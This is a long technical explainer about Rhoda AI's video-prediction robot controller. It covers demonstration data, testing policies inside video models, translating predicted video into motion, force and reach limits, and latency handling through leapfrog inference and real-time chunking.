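Ten hours is a lot by this standard. It is enough time for 300 demonstrations of a two-minute job, while 80 such demonstrations would take two hours and 40 minutes. But Rhoda's jobs may be harder than laboratory tasks, and a factory needs a robot that almost never fails. Hours of demonstrations are a poor measure of efficiency without the resulting success rate.

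The same experiments provide the best test of the underlying idea. The researchers used the same demonstrations and starting positions for every policy, and ran each one 101 times across four tasks on a real two-armed robot. Cosmos Policy scored highest on three of the four, although the VLAs were pre-trained on far more robot data. The VLAs did well on the first two tasks but had trouble with the candies and the ziploc bag. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT+, often reached between two candies. The researchers suspect that its training method blurs together different possible movements, much as a network that minimises average error would show a faint ball on each side of the table.

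The same network scored 18.7 points lower at folding a shirt, at 80.8, when it was trained from random starting weights instead of being pre-trained on video. Its movements also became so jerky that the researchers stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot. In a simulated benchmark, the drop was only 3.9 points. Video pre-training therefore seems to help most on real robots with few demonstrations (15 for the shirt), although a single real task can't establish that.

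These results make Rhoda's claim more believable, but Cosmos Policy is a different system that generates actions together with a single future moment. Rhoda AI's March research post doesn't report training a VLA on the same recordings as the DVA. A fairly simple experiment would be to train a strong VLA on the same ten hours, run both systems from the same starting positions and count the successes. Until someone does this, Rhoda's claim to need a thousand times less data than VLAs is mostly a comparison of its own post-training data with other companies' pre-training data.

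Whether ten hours is a lot also depends on the customer. Wooten told Koetsier that it is very little if the robot then does the job for years. But a warehouse may receive a new type of item every couple of hours, and a robot that needs ten hours of recordings for each one would never catch up.

### Watching what the robot is about to do

A VLA such as RT-2 outputs numbers that a person can learn very little from. A DVA generates a video before the robot moves, so an engineer can see what the system was trying to do. Suppose the robot misses a cup. If the video shows the gripper closing beside the handle, the error arose in the video model, and more demonstrations of that grasp may help. If the video shows a perfect grasp, the error arose later, in the inverse dynamics model or the motors. Engineers can also check the video for errors unrelated to the robot's movements. Common failures of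 video generators, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), include objects that appear, vanish or change shape in physically impossible ways.

The video shows what the model predicted but not why, and two models that generate the same half second of video may behave very differently a minute later. A person can't approve each prediction, because a new one arrives several times a second, but software can do some of the checking. 1X, for example, uses its inverse dynamics model to reject generated videos whose movements don't fit the robot's joints.

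Half a second of video is also too short to show whether a robot will finish a job. To see further ahead, engineers can feed each prediction back into the model as if it were camera footage. This produces a long rollout without using a robot, and they could compare two versions of a model by watching their rollouts from the same starting image.

But a long rollout differs from real control because no camera images arrive to correct it. Suppose each half-second prediction has a 1% chance of adding an error that later predictions don't correct. A 30-second rollout chains 60 predictions, so only about 55% of rollouts (0.99⁶⁰) would be free of these errors. The same model might still control a robot well when new camera images can correct its predictions.

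Rollouts can also show the robot succeeding where it would really fail. If the generated gripper closes beside a cup but the next prediction shows the cup in its grip, the rest of the video will continue from a successful grasp. A real camera would show the cup still on the table. The robot in the video also always moves exactly as predicted, so the rollout can't reveal errors in translating video into motion.

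Developers have learned to make long rollouts look much better. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to respond to robot commands, then distilled it into a faster version that generates about 11 frames a second. People could interact with it for more than a minute before the picture degraded. A clear picture doesn't guarantee correct physics, so other researchers have compared generated results with real ones.

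### Testing policies inside a video model

These researchers mostly use a video model as a simulator for separate policies. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the video model predicts the next image given that action, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot in the generated video completed the task. Such a simulator takes the robot's actions as input, unlike the video model Rhoda describes. None of these studies tested FutureVision, but they give a good idea of how far engineers can trust generated video.

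The simulator must predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues note that most robot datasets consist of expert demonstrations, and video models trained on them often don't respond properly to other actions. They therefore pre-trained DreamDojo on about 44,700 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Because these videos lack robot commands, a separate network inferred a compact description of the action between each pair of frames. The researchers found that training on the video without these descriptions taught the model some physics but left it less responsive to a robot's actions.

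Studies report the agreement between generated and real results in two main ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 30% of real attempts, and in 90%, 80% and 50% of generated ones. The correlation is 0.99, although every generated success rate is 10 or 20 points too high. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, counts only errors in the order of the policies. For each policy, researchers find the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy it is wrongly ranked against, then average those gaps. In this example the average is zero because the order is right.

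*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its video model preserved the ranking of different policies. The model reproduced arm movements closely but had trouble with realistic contact between robots and objects. In 2025, 1X also reported that its video model's results correlated highly with real tests, and said it could use the model to choose the best version of a policy from a training run.

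Agreement had become very high by the second half of 2026. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, and found a correlation of 0.989 with their real scores. The tests took the equivalent of 100 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies from the same leaderboard in 90 sessions each. It found a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of only 0.002.

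The video model in the second study had an easier task than RoboWorld's in one respect. It received the first image and the whole sequence of actions the policy had taken, so the policy never had to react to generated images. In RoboWorld, the policy chose each action from the latest generated image, so an error in the video could lead it to do something it would never have done on a real robot. This makes RoboWorld's high correlation more impressive.

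Both results concern averages over many attempts, and generated video can still be wrong about a single attempt. It also tends to be too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on tasks such as putting a banana in a box, in a small test with five real attempts for each policy and task. It found that its video model made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the same problem with 240 action sequences from four VLAs. The baseline models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. The best-fitting straight line through their results would give an 8.7% success rate to a policy that always fails.

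DreamTrue's additional training, which aimed to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully, cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its "real" results came from a conventional simulator, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles real friction or soft objects. An error of seven points is small enough to separate a good policy from a bad one, but a factory couldn't use the method to determine whether a robot will succeed 99% or 95% of the time.

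Unfamiliar scenes may be the greatest difficulty. *PolaRiS* (2025) tested video-model evaluation in varied environments that the models hadn't seen and found a rank violation of 0.22, which means the evaluation misordered policies with large differences in real performance. PolaRiS presents a competing method based on simulated copies of real scenes, which was a reason to look for weaknesses in video models, and those models have improved since. The study also found that an ordinary simulation benchmark can mislead. Nearly all the policies it tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to excellent.

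Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers choose. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may be inaccurate for one that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the video. A company can therefore use generated video to discard weaker policies without testing them on a robot, but it still has to test the promising ones on a real robot, especially if they move in ways that earlier versions didn't.

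## Translating predicted video into robot motion

A video of a gripper closing on a cup contains no motor commands, so FutureVision's inverse dynamics model has to infer them.

### Inferring an action from its result

Write *o* for what the cameras record at one moment and *a* for the robot's action. An ordinary policy chooses the next action from the past alone:

policy: p(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ)

An inverse dynamics model also receives the frames that follow the action:

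inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, oₜ₊₁ … oₜ₊ₖ)

In training, those later frames come from a recording. On a working robot they don't exist yet, so the system uses the video model's predicted frames instead.

The extra frames make the problem much easier. Suppose a box stands between the gripper and a cup. In half of the demonstrations the operator steers 10 cm to the left of the box, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. The images just before the turn are the same in both cases, so earlier frames don't determine which way to go. A policy that minimises its average squared error will output the mean of −10 and +10, which is zero, and drive the gripper into the box. If the network also receives a frame from half a second later that shows the gripper on the left, the best output is −10.

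Many newer policies avoid the averaging problem by generating actions with diffusion. But they still have to learn from robot data both which routes are reasonable and how to move along them. A DVA splits the work:

p(action | past) = Σ p(future | past) · p(action | past, future)

The sum runs over all possible futures, but in practice the system samples one. It can learn the first factor from web video, and needs recordings of a robot's actions only for the second. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for its own robot model, that once a video model has selected one of the possible futures, producing the actions is a far simpler task for the network that does it.

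### From labelling videos to controlling robots

In 2022, OpenAI used an inverse dynamics model to label Minecraft videos, which players had uploaded in huge numbers without a record of the keys they pressed. For this project, called Video PreTraining, OpenAI paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and trained the inverse dynamics model on about 2,000 hours of these recordings. The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the players' likely actions, and OpenAI trained an ordinary policy on the result by behavioural cloning. OpenAI didn't use the inverse dynamics model to play the game, because it needed future frames, which aren't available during play.

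Robot developers have copied this method. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model that infers "pseudo-actions" for videos without action labels, so that a robot model can train on them as if they came from another type of robot.

UniPi, which Yilun Du and others presented in 2023, made the inverse dynamics model part of the controller. A video model generated footage of a task from a written instruction, and a separate network inferred the action that led from each generated frame to the next. Rhoda's DVA, unveiled three years later, has the same basic structure.

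The design of the translator can matter a great deal. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, a system from MIT that pairs a video model with a translator based on the Jacobian, a standard tool for relating joint movements to motion in space. For every pixel *p* in the image, a network predicts a small matrix *J(p)* that specifies how the pixel would shift if each joint moved slightly:

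δp = J(p) · δa

Other software measures how far each pixel shifts between two predicted frames. The controller then looks for the action that best explains all the shifts together:

δa = the action that minimises Σ ‖J(p) · δa − δp‖² + λ‖δa‖²

If turning a joint one degree moves the fingertip 10 pixels, and the fingertip moves 30 pixels in the video, the joint has to turn about three degrees. The λ term keeps the action small when the pixels give little information.

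In simulation, VERA succeeded in 94.0% of attempts with a robot arm and 70.0% with a 16-joint hand that had to turn a cube. When the researchers kept the video model but replaced VERA's translator with their best reconstruction of UniPi's, success fell to zero on both. The translator mattered less on a simple pushing task, where the same change lowered success from 92.5% to 74.4%.

### What Rhoda has described

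Rhoda AI describes its inverse dynamics model as small compared with its video model. The inverse dynamics model outputs the motion of the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, and a separate controller turns that into joint movements. Predicting end-effector motion suits a camera-based system because the gripper's path is usually visible even when some of the joints aren't.

The company says the translator needs about ten hours of data for each type of robot and works across tasks. This is a different requirement from the "ten hours of teleoperation data" for a new task, though The Robot Report puts both under post-training. Demonstrations teach the video model what the robot should do, while the other data teach the translator how the robot's movements look on camera. If no recordings were shared, five tasks on one type of robot might take ten hours of data for the translator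 and fifty for the demonstrations. Some recordings can probably serve both purposes, because a demonstration contains both the images and the movements.

Rhoda also accepts random motion as training data. A policy can't learn to pack a box from random motion, but a translator can learn from it because each movement can be paired with the action that produced it, even if the movement achieves nothing. A robot could therefore collect much of the data without a skilled operator, as Finn and Levine's arms did with their random pushes. But random motion rarely includes a firm grasp, a heavy lift or a part sliding into a tight slot, so a translator trained mainly on free movement may be least accurate at the moments of contact that decide whether a job succeeds.

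Ten hours is plausible for one robot with familiar cameras. Pai and colleagues used even less data to train two action networks for a pair of humanoid hands: 1 hour 33 minutes for sorting packages and 2 hours 14 minutes for stowing a measuring tape. But each network did only one job, and their video model had also trained on 200 hours of more varied robot footage.

### Bad predictions or bad translations?

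When a DVA robot misses a cup, either the network that predicts the video or the one that translates it into motion may have caused the error. To find out which, researchers can replace the predicted video with a recording of an expert doing the task. They call this an oracle study because the translator receives a perfect forecast.

Pai and colleagues tried this with mimic-video, whose action network uses the video model's internal features rather than finished frames. The system succeeded nearly every time when those features came from recordings of what actually happened next, whether or not the researchers had adapted the video model to robot footage. It succeeded less often with features from predicted video, though adapting the video model helped. The researchers conclude that control "effectively reduces to visual prediction", so improving the video model should improve the robot's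 performance.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment, because a recorded future always shows a movement that the robot was able to make, and a generated one may not. The team's other results also suggest that better-looking video isn't always more useful. When they added noise to recorded futures, the action network was most accurate at a noise level of about 0.4, where 0 is a clean video and 1 is pure noise. With predicted futures, average success across their simulated tasks was highest at 1, before the video model had removed any noise. The researchers suspect that finished predictions contain errors unlike any in the action network's training data. A translator that works from finished video would be more exposed to such errors.

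In October, Zhao, Ye and colleagues ran a harder version of the test, on tasks missing from the training data (*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, 2026). They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of recordings, mostly of real and simulated robots, then froze it so that it couldn't adapt to bad video. The model outputs the gripper's start and end points in the image, its change in distance from the camera, its rotation, and whether it should open or close. Ordinary geometry converts these into a position in space. All the tests were in simulation, and the table gives the results on LIBERO.

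| What the simulated robot followed | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 72.3% |
| Recorded video, translated | 57.0% |
| Video generated by Cosmos, translated | 0.4% |
| Video generated by Wan2.2, translated | 0.3% |
| Cosmos video after training with the translator | 51.7% |
| Wan2.2 video after training with the translator | 47.0% |

Translating video into robot motion lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and replacing recorded video with generated video eliminated nearly all the remaining successes. Even when the researchers generated 50 Cosmos videos for each starting position, at least one worked in only 5.9% of cases.

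Human raters judged 77% of a sample of 200 Cosmos videos plausible and thought 67.5% showed a completed task, but only 0.5% worked. In another experiment, shifting the gripper by four pixels relative to the object in short recorded clips reduced success from 75.5% to 23.0%, though raters still judged 86% of the clips plausible. A similar edit to the background reduced success only to 72.5%.

If the robot fails at a grasp that looks perfect in the predicted video, an engineer may blame the translator or the motors when the cause is an error of a few pixels in the video, too small to notice.

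Zhao's team found a way to use the translator to correct the video model. During training, they pass each generated frame through the frozen translator and compare the resulting action with two others: the one it infers from the recorded frame, and the one the robot really took. If *D* is the translator, *o* the current frame, *o′* the recorded next frame and *ô′* the generated one, a simplified version of the added loss is:

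loss = ‖D(o, ô′) − D(o, o′)‖² + ‖D(o, ô′) − a‖²

Training adjusts the video model to reduce this loss but leaves the translator unchanged. An error in the colour of the wall adds little to the loss because it hardly affects the inferred action, but a misplaced gripper adds a lot, even if it fills only a few pixels.

With this extra loss, about half of the generated videos worked. The video models might have learned to produce images that suited this particular translator, so the researchers also tried the Wan2.2 videos with two others. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the lighting and camera position, success rose from 0.5% to 29.9% with the original translator, from 1.8% to 26.8% with the second, and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the third, so the improvement doesn't depend on the original translator.

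The near-zero results before this training don't mean FutureVision should fail. Zhao's team generated only one video, from the starting image, and followed it, whereas FutureVision keeps predicting from new camera images. Rhoda also post-trains its model on the job it will do. When Zhao's team adapted a version of Cosmos with 50 demonstrations of each target task, success rose from 3.6% to 54.2%, close to the 57.2% they got from recorded video. That is good evidence for Rhoda's current practice, but less encouraging for the hope Wooten described to Koetsier, that in perhaps one to two years robots will do new jobs from text or a visual instruction alone.

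The study also shows how much data a translator needs to work in unfamiliar settings. The success rate with recorded video was 1.7% after training on 500 hours of data and 57.0% after about 9,500 hours. Rhoda's ten hours can still be enough, because its translator only has to handle one type of robot. But moving the cameras or changing the gripper may well require new recordings.

VERA's developers, by contrast, blamed its failures on translation. On a real arm in a new setting, VERA followed 60% of simple commands, such as picking up a named object. DreamZero, which predicts video and actions in one network, followed 90%, and a VLA called π0.5 followed 30%. In VERA's failed attempts, the predicted video consistently showed the completed task, though some of those videos may have contained errors too small to see, as in Zhao's experiment. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that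 translation is solved. The near-perfect oracle results came from recorded video, while VERA had to act on generated video in a new setting.

### When the gripper is out of sight

A translator can't measure the gripper's movement when the gripper is out of view. In 300 of Zhao's test cases, the gripper was visible and replaying the recorded actions worked. Translating the recorded video worked in 93.7% of those cases. Across all the LIBERO tasks, translation succeeded about 79% as often as replay. Hidden grippers probably explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues say their translator can't handle tasks in which the gripper is out of view for long periods.

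Their translator used one external camera. Adding others, such as one on the wrist, would help when a robot reaches into a deep box. Joint readings are of limited help because they give only the gripper's current position. The translator also needs the gripper's next position, which only the predicted video contains.

Poor images can be just as damaging. When the researchers added sensor noise to recorded video, translation never succeeded, although replaying the recorded actions still worked 83.8% of the time. Two other translators trained on the same kind of scene succeeded 0.9% and 3.6% of the time.

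### Forces that don't show in the image

A gripper pressing on a steel lid with 5 newtons of force looks the same as one pressing with 50, because nothing visibly bends. Pressing harder moves no pixels, so in VERA's equation J(p) · δa is zero and the λ term selects no extra action. VERA's developers acknowledge that their system can't reason about force from ordinary colour images, and that translation gets worse when a movement causes little visible change. Soft objects are easier, since a dent in a cardboard box gives some indication of how hard the robot is squeezing it.

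A robot can press on a surface without measuring force if it aims for a point slightly beyond that surface. Many controllers then behave roughly like a spring, so the force is the stiffness multiplied by the distance between the target and where the arm stops. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, aiming 1 mm too deep produces 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and aiming 4 mm too deep produces 40 newtons. A position error that would be harmless in open air can therefore crush a part or jam it in its slot.

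Heavy or large loads also magnify small errors. A 10 kg box would pull the same arm down by about 1 cm unless the controller compensated for the weight, and a translator trained on an empty gripper would not have learned to add the extra lift. Rotation errors have a greater effect on larger loads. Tilting the gripper by one degree moves the far end of a 50 cm box by almost 9 mm.

Closed-loop control can correct much of this, because a sagging box shows up in the next camera images. But it can't correct errors the cameras don't capture. If two arms hold a rigid box and their target positions are 4 mm too close together, each arm acts as a spring and they squeeze the box with an extra 20 newtons. The box doesn't move, so the next predictions don't reflect the error.

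### Movements the robot can't make

The predicted video may show a motion that exceeds the robot's physical limits. Suppose the gripper in the video travels 40 cm in half a second, but the real arm can move at only 50 cm per second. After half a second, the arm will have covered 25 cm and will be 15 cm short. The next prediction starts from the arm's real position, so the robot may only finish late. This delay is harmless if the robot is reaching for a cup on a table, but it could make the robot miss a cup moving on a conveyor belt.

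A target beyond the arm's reach is worse, because the robot could stop at the same limit repeatedly while each new prediction shows it reaching the shelf. 1X's method of rejecting videos whose movements don't fit the robot's joints would catch this, but the system would still need to generate a feasible alternative.

If the translator predicts only the end effector's motion, the controller must still choose how to position the rest of the arm. Three numbers for position and three for rotation fully describe where a gripper should be, but the industrial arm Rhoda uses has seven joints. The arm can therefore hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in many different positions, some of which may collide with a shelf or the other arm. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of the gripper's motion can leave the controller with no safe way to follow it.

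### Force and touch sensing at Rhoda

Rhoda hasn't disclosed any force or touch sensor that feeds into FutureVision. Industrial arms can often estimate the force on them from joint or motor readings, so the controller may use those estimates even if the two networks don't.

Rhoda's job advertisements suggest that it is interested in touch. *Research Member of Technical Staff*, posted by Prelude Ventures, lists experience with tactile sensors or force feedback as desirable but not required. *Senior Actuator Engineer (Hands Team)*, posted by Rhoda AI in July 2026, shows that the company is developing its own robotic hand. It mentions "drive and sensing integration" but doesn't specify what the hand will sense.

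Adding touch would also bring back the data shortage that Rhoda's approach is meant to avoid. Web videos don't record fingertip pressure, so the company would have to collect that data with robots or wearable devices.

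## Keeping the robot moving while the model computes

Generating video takes time, and the scene in front of the robot keeps changing in the meantime. The simplest way to handle the delay is to stop the arm, take a picture, compute the next movement, carry it out and stop again. If computing and moving each take 250 milliseconds, the robot stands still half the time.

The pauses also make the robot worse at its job. Operators don't freeze twice a second when they record demonstrations, so a robot that does moves in a way its training data never showed. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) compared continuous motion with stop-and-go motion at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The continuously moving robot finished tasks sooner even when the pauses weren't counted, because it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries.

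Most large robot models have this problem. Many robots need a new command every 20 ms, but Black and colleagues cite a VLA that took 321 ms per prediction on a data-centre chip, even after its developers optimised it for speed. Models that generate video tend to be even slower. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* reports about half a second per prediction for LingBot-VA on a single workstation chip, and lists this delay among the system's limitations.

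### Leapfrog inference

Rhoda's solution is to compute the next movement while the robot carries out the current one. The company calls this leapfrog inference ("inference" means running a trained model). One round works like this:

1. The robot starts movement A, which the system has already computed.
2. The video model receives the latest camera images, along with movement A.
3. It generates video that extends past the end of A.
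4. The inverse dynamics model translates the part after A into movement B.
5. When A ends, the robot continues with B, and the video model starts again with new images.

The model needs movement A as an input because the latest image shows the arm at the start of A, while B has to begin where A ends. It also needs A because diffusion involves randomness, so the model can make two different predictions from almost the same image. Suppose the gripper again has to go around a box to reach a cup, and A has started taking the arm around the left. Without A as an input, the next prediction might go around the right. If the two routes are 10 cm apart when the robot switches, and the next command is due in 20 ms, the arm would have to move at 5 metres per second, which would make a real arm jerk or shut down.

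Averaging overlapping predictions doesn't solve the problem. When Black and colleagues tried it on a real robot with 100 ms of added delay, the arm shook so much that its protective stop switched it off.

### How far ahead the model has to predict

The robot can move without pausing only if each prediction lasts until the next one is ready. Let *L* be the latency, the time from taking an image to having a movement ready. Let *T* be the time between the starts of consecutive predictions, and *H* the horizon, how far each prediction reaches beyond its starting image.

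If the first prediction starts at time 0, it is ready at *L* and lasts until *H*. The second starts at *T* and is ready at *T + L*. The robot has to follow the first prediction until then, so:

H ≥ L + T

In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for VLAs, but they measure time in robot commands instead of milliseconds.

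The figures that Wooten gave Koetsier in July 2026 make a useful illustration: the model takes about 250 ms to generate a prediction that covers about 500 ms. If it starts a new prediction as soon as it finishes the last, the timeline looks like this:

| Time | Video model | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts prediction 1, which covers 0 to 500 ms | Carries out an earlier movement |
| 250 ms | Finishes prediction 1 and starts prediction 2, which covers 250 to 750 ms | Follows prediction 1 from its 250 ms mark |
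| 500 ms | Finishes prediction 2 and starts prediction 3, which covers 500 to 1,000 ms | Switches to prediction 2 |

The latency and the interval are each 250 ms, so together they fill the 500 ms horizon. The robot uses only the second half of each prediction, because the first half has already passed when the computation ends.

This leaves no spare time. If prediction 2 took 270 ms, the robot would have nothing to do for 20 ms. The cameras and the inverse dynamics model also need some time. The real system therefore probably generates video a little faster than these rounded figures imply, or predicts a little further ahead. Wooten said the model makes a prediction a couple of times a second or more, but declined to be more exact.

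A second computer couldn't shorten the interval simply by starting prediction 2 at 125 ms. Prediction 2 has to continue the movement in prediction 1, which the robot will follow from 250 ms onwards, but the first computer won't have finished prediction 1 by 125 ms.

### How quickly the robot can react

Suppose someone knocks the cup aside at 240 ms in this timeline. The image taken at 250 ms shows the change, so the robot can respond when it switches to prediction 2 at 500 ms, 260 ms after the knock. If the knock comes at 260 ms, that image was taken too early to show it. The model doesn't receive an image of the change until 500 ms, so the robot can't respond until 750 ms, 490 ms after the knock.

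The reaction time therefore ranges from *L* to *L + T*, or from 250 to 500 ms, and averages 375 ms if events come at random moments. *FASTER* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for VLAs. It criticises earlier work on real-time control for concentrating on smooth motion and often overlooking reaction time. A robot that moves smoothly can still react too late when an object, such as a cup, changes position.

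Leapfrog inference shortens reaction time compared with stopping to compute. A robot that alternates 250 ms of computing with 250 ms of movement takes a new image only every 500 ms, so its reaction time ranges from 250 to 750 ms. But overlapping computation with movement cannot bring the reaction time below the latency, which would require a faster computer or a model that needs less computation.

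Starting predictions more often isn't always better, even when a system has computing time to spare. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that shorter intervals between predictions can make a robot more responsive, but require more computing and more switches between separately generated movements. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes changing the interval as the robot works, leaving a long gap while little is happening and starting a new prediction at once when the scene changes. This wouldn't speed up the robot in the timeline above, because its model is already computing all the time.

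### Can the model run in the cloud?

Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda could run its video model in the cloud. He said that if sending a prediction to the robot and processing it takes 100 ms, enough of the half second is left for the prediction to be useful.

With his rounded figures, a prediction would arrive after 350 ms, with 150 ms of it still usable. The next prediction would arrive 250 ms later, so the robot would have no instructions for 100 ms of every 250 ms. Continuous motion would require a horizon of at least 350 + 250 = 600 ms.

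Predicting further ahead doesn't necessarily solve this, since longer videos usually take longer to generate. Suppose the model runs *k* times faster than real time, so that a prediction of length *H* takes *H/k*, and the network adds a delay *N*. The latency is then *H/k + N* and the interval *H/k*, so the condition becomes:

H ≥ 2H/k + N

At twice real time, *k* is 2 and the condition becomes H ≥ H + N, which no horizon can satisfy if there is any network delay. At 2.5 times real time, a 500 ms prediction takes 200 ms to compute, which just meets the condition with a 100 ms network delay (200 + 200 + 100 = 500). So Wooten's claim holds only if the model runs somewhat faster than "twice real time", or if its computing time grows more slowly than the length of the video. Both are plausible, since he was speaking in round numbers.

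A remote computer can also make up for the network delay by being faster. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) compares computers on the robot, nearby servers and cloud data centres. Servers usually give faster results, even with consumer graphics chips. The robot's own computer is faster when the mobile connection is 4G or slower, or the data centre is far away. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a server connected by Wi-Fi can have about a third of the latency of a computer on the robot. It also cites a finding that on-board computing can reduce a robot's operating time by up to about 45%, because it drains the battery.

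Battery life shouldn't matter much for the industrial arms Rhoda uses now, which stand on fixed platforms, but it will matter for the wheeled robot the company is building. On-board computers are also improving, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) finds that running VLAs on them is increasingly feasible. These comparisons all used VLAs. A larger video model would benefit more from a powerful server, but it would also leave less time for network delays.

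A server inside the factory looks like the best compromise. Black and colleagues measured only 10 to 20 ms of extra delay over a local network. A factory server also avoids most of the risk that an internet connection will slow down for a second. A half-second prediction can cover a short delay, but the robot has to stop when the prediction runs out.

### Slow prediction and fast control

The video model doesn't drive the motors directly. Wooten says prediction can run remotely a few times a second, but Rhoda "definitely" wants low-level control on the robot. If the low-level controller sent 50 commands a second, a typical rate in the Physical Intelligence experiments, it would send 12 or 13 for every new prediction in the timeline.

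This controller can correct some errors without waiting for the video model. If a heavy box pulls the arm below its planned path, the joint sensors register the difference and the controller can increase the motor torque within a few hundredths of a second. But the joint sensors can't detect that someone has moved the cup, so the robot has to wait for a new prediction before it changes course.

The difference matters when developers quote speeds in hertz (times per second). Zhang and colleagues give a peak rate of 225 Hz for LingBot-VA 2.0, which counts commands rather than predictions. The model makes one prediction every 142 ms, or about seven a second, and each contains 32 commands.

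### Real-time chunking

Most VLAs also produce commands in sequences, called chunks, so their developers had to solve the same problem. In 2025, Black and colleagues introduced real-time chunking, in which the VLA generates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The software keeps the commands that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and the VLA generates the rest to fit them, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph. The software also pulls the commands that come just after the kept ones towards the old chunk, but pulls later commands less so that the robot can respond to the new image.

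The team tested real-time chunking with the VLA π0.5 on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. Each chunk contained 50 commands and covered one second. The VLA took 97 ms to generate a chunk with real-time chunking and 76 ms without it. The team also added delays of 100 and 200 ms to imitate a larger model or a distant server.

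In 480 trials, the robot using real-time chunking completed the tasks just as quickly with the added delays as without them, while the stop-and-go robot became steadily slower. Real-time chunking also had a clear advantage in lighting the candle, the only task that didn't allow retries.

This is encouraging for Rhoda because it shows that a robot can do delicate work with a total delay of more than 300 ms. But objects in these tasks mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them. In simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, the success rate rose whenever the researchers updated the plan more often. Smooth motion doesn't make up for a delay when the robot has to react to a moving object, such as a ball it is trying to catch.

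The extra 21 ms comes from calculations that make the new chunk fit the old one. Black and colleagues later removed this delay by moving the work into training. They gave the VLA the first part of a recorded movement and trained it to generate the rest, varying the length of the first part to imitate delays of up to 200 ms. On a remote server, the total delay fell from 135 to 108 ms, and the robot built boxes and made espresso about as well as before. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, refined the training and reduced jerkiness by 9.6% in simulations with long delays.

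Leapfrog inference also requires the next movement to fit the one under way. But a DVA has to generate video as well as commands, so it can go wrong in another way.

### When predicted video crowds out the camera

While the robot carries out a movement, the camera images of its result don't exist yet. When LingBot-VA's developers first overlapped computing with movement, they used the video that the model had already generated for that movement instead. But video models tend to produce smooth continuations, so LingBot-VA tended to extend its own earlier video and gave too little weight to the last real image. If the real gripper had missed its grasp, the next prediction could continue as if the grasp had succeeded.

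FutureVision solves this by discarding the old video and generating a new one from the latest real image and the movement under way. The model predicts where that movement will lead, then plans the next movement from there.

*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* measures the effect on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. When the robot waited for each prediction, it succeeded 92.0% of the time overall and 90.4% of the time on three-step tasks. Overlapping movement and prediction without the correction reduced success to 74.3% overall and 32.9% on three-step tasks, where errors have more time to build up. With the correction, success was 90.4% overall and 85.6% on three-step tasks, and the robot finished about twice as fast as when it waited.

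Zhang and colleagues argue that their version of this method differs from leapfrog inference because it accounts for the current movement and returns to real images after every chunk. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, since Rhoda also gives its model the current movement and new camera images. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison, and Rhoda hasn't published success rates with and without leapfrog inference, so it is unclear how much reliability, if any, Rhoda gives up for continuous motion.

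The published speeds come from different hardware and can't show which design is most efficient, but they give a sense of the range:

| System | Computing time per prediction | Length of each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| FutureVision, from Wooten's rounded figures | About 250 ms | About 500 ms |
| π0.5 with real-time chunking | 97 ms | 50 commands (1 second) |
| LingBot-VA | About 500 ms | 16 commands |
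| LingBot-VA 2.0 | 142 ms | 32 commands |

Engineering cut LingBot-VA 2.0's time per prediction from 927 ms in an early version to 142 ms. Training the model to remove noise in fewer steps halved the time to 466 ms. Less precise arithmetic and a more efficient way of reading stored history brought it down to 272 ms, and removing repeated preparation and needless waiting in the software around the model accounted for the rest of the reduction.

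Reaction time depends on the interval between predictions as well as the computing time, so a short computing time doesn't guarantee a quick reaction. If a robot sends 50 commands a second, a chunk of 32 lasts 640 ms. A system that always finishes one chunk before starting the next would then react after 640 to 1,280 ms, even if its model needs only 142 ms to compute. Running the commands faster or switching chunks early would shorten the reaction time.

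### Jobs that suit these reaction times

A reaction time of 250 to 500 ms is fast enough for much of the work Rhoda targets, such as unpacking boxes, sorting parts and loading trays. The objects usually stay still until the robot touches them, and if one has shifted, the delay is brief. People aren't much faster, typically taking about 250 ms to respond to something they see.

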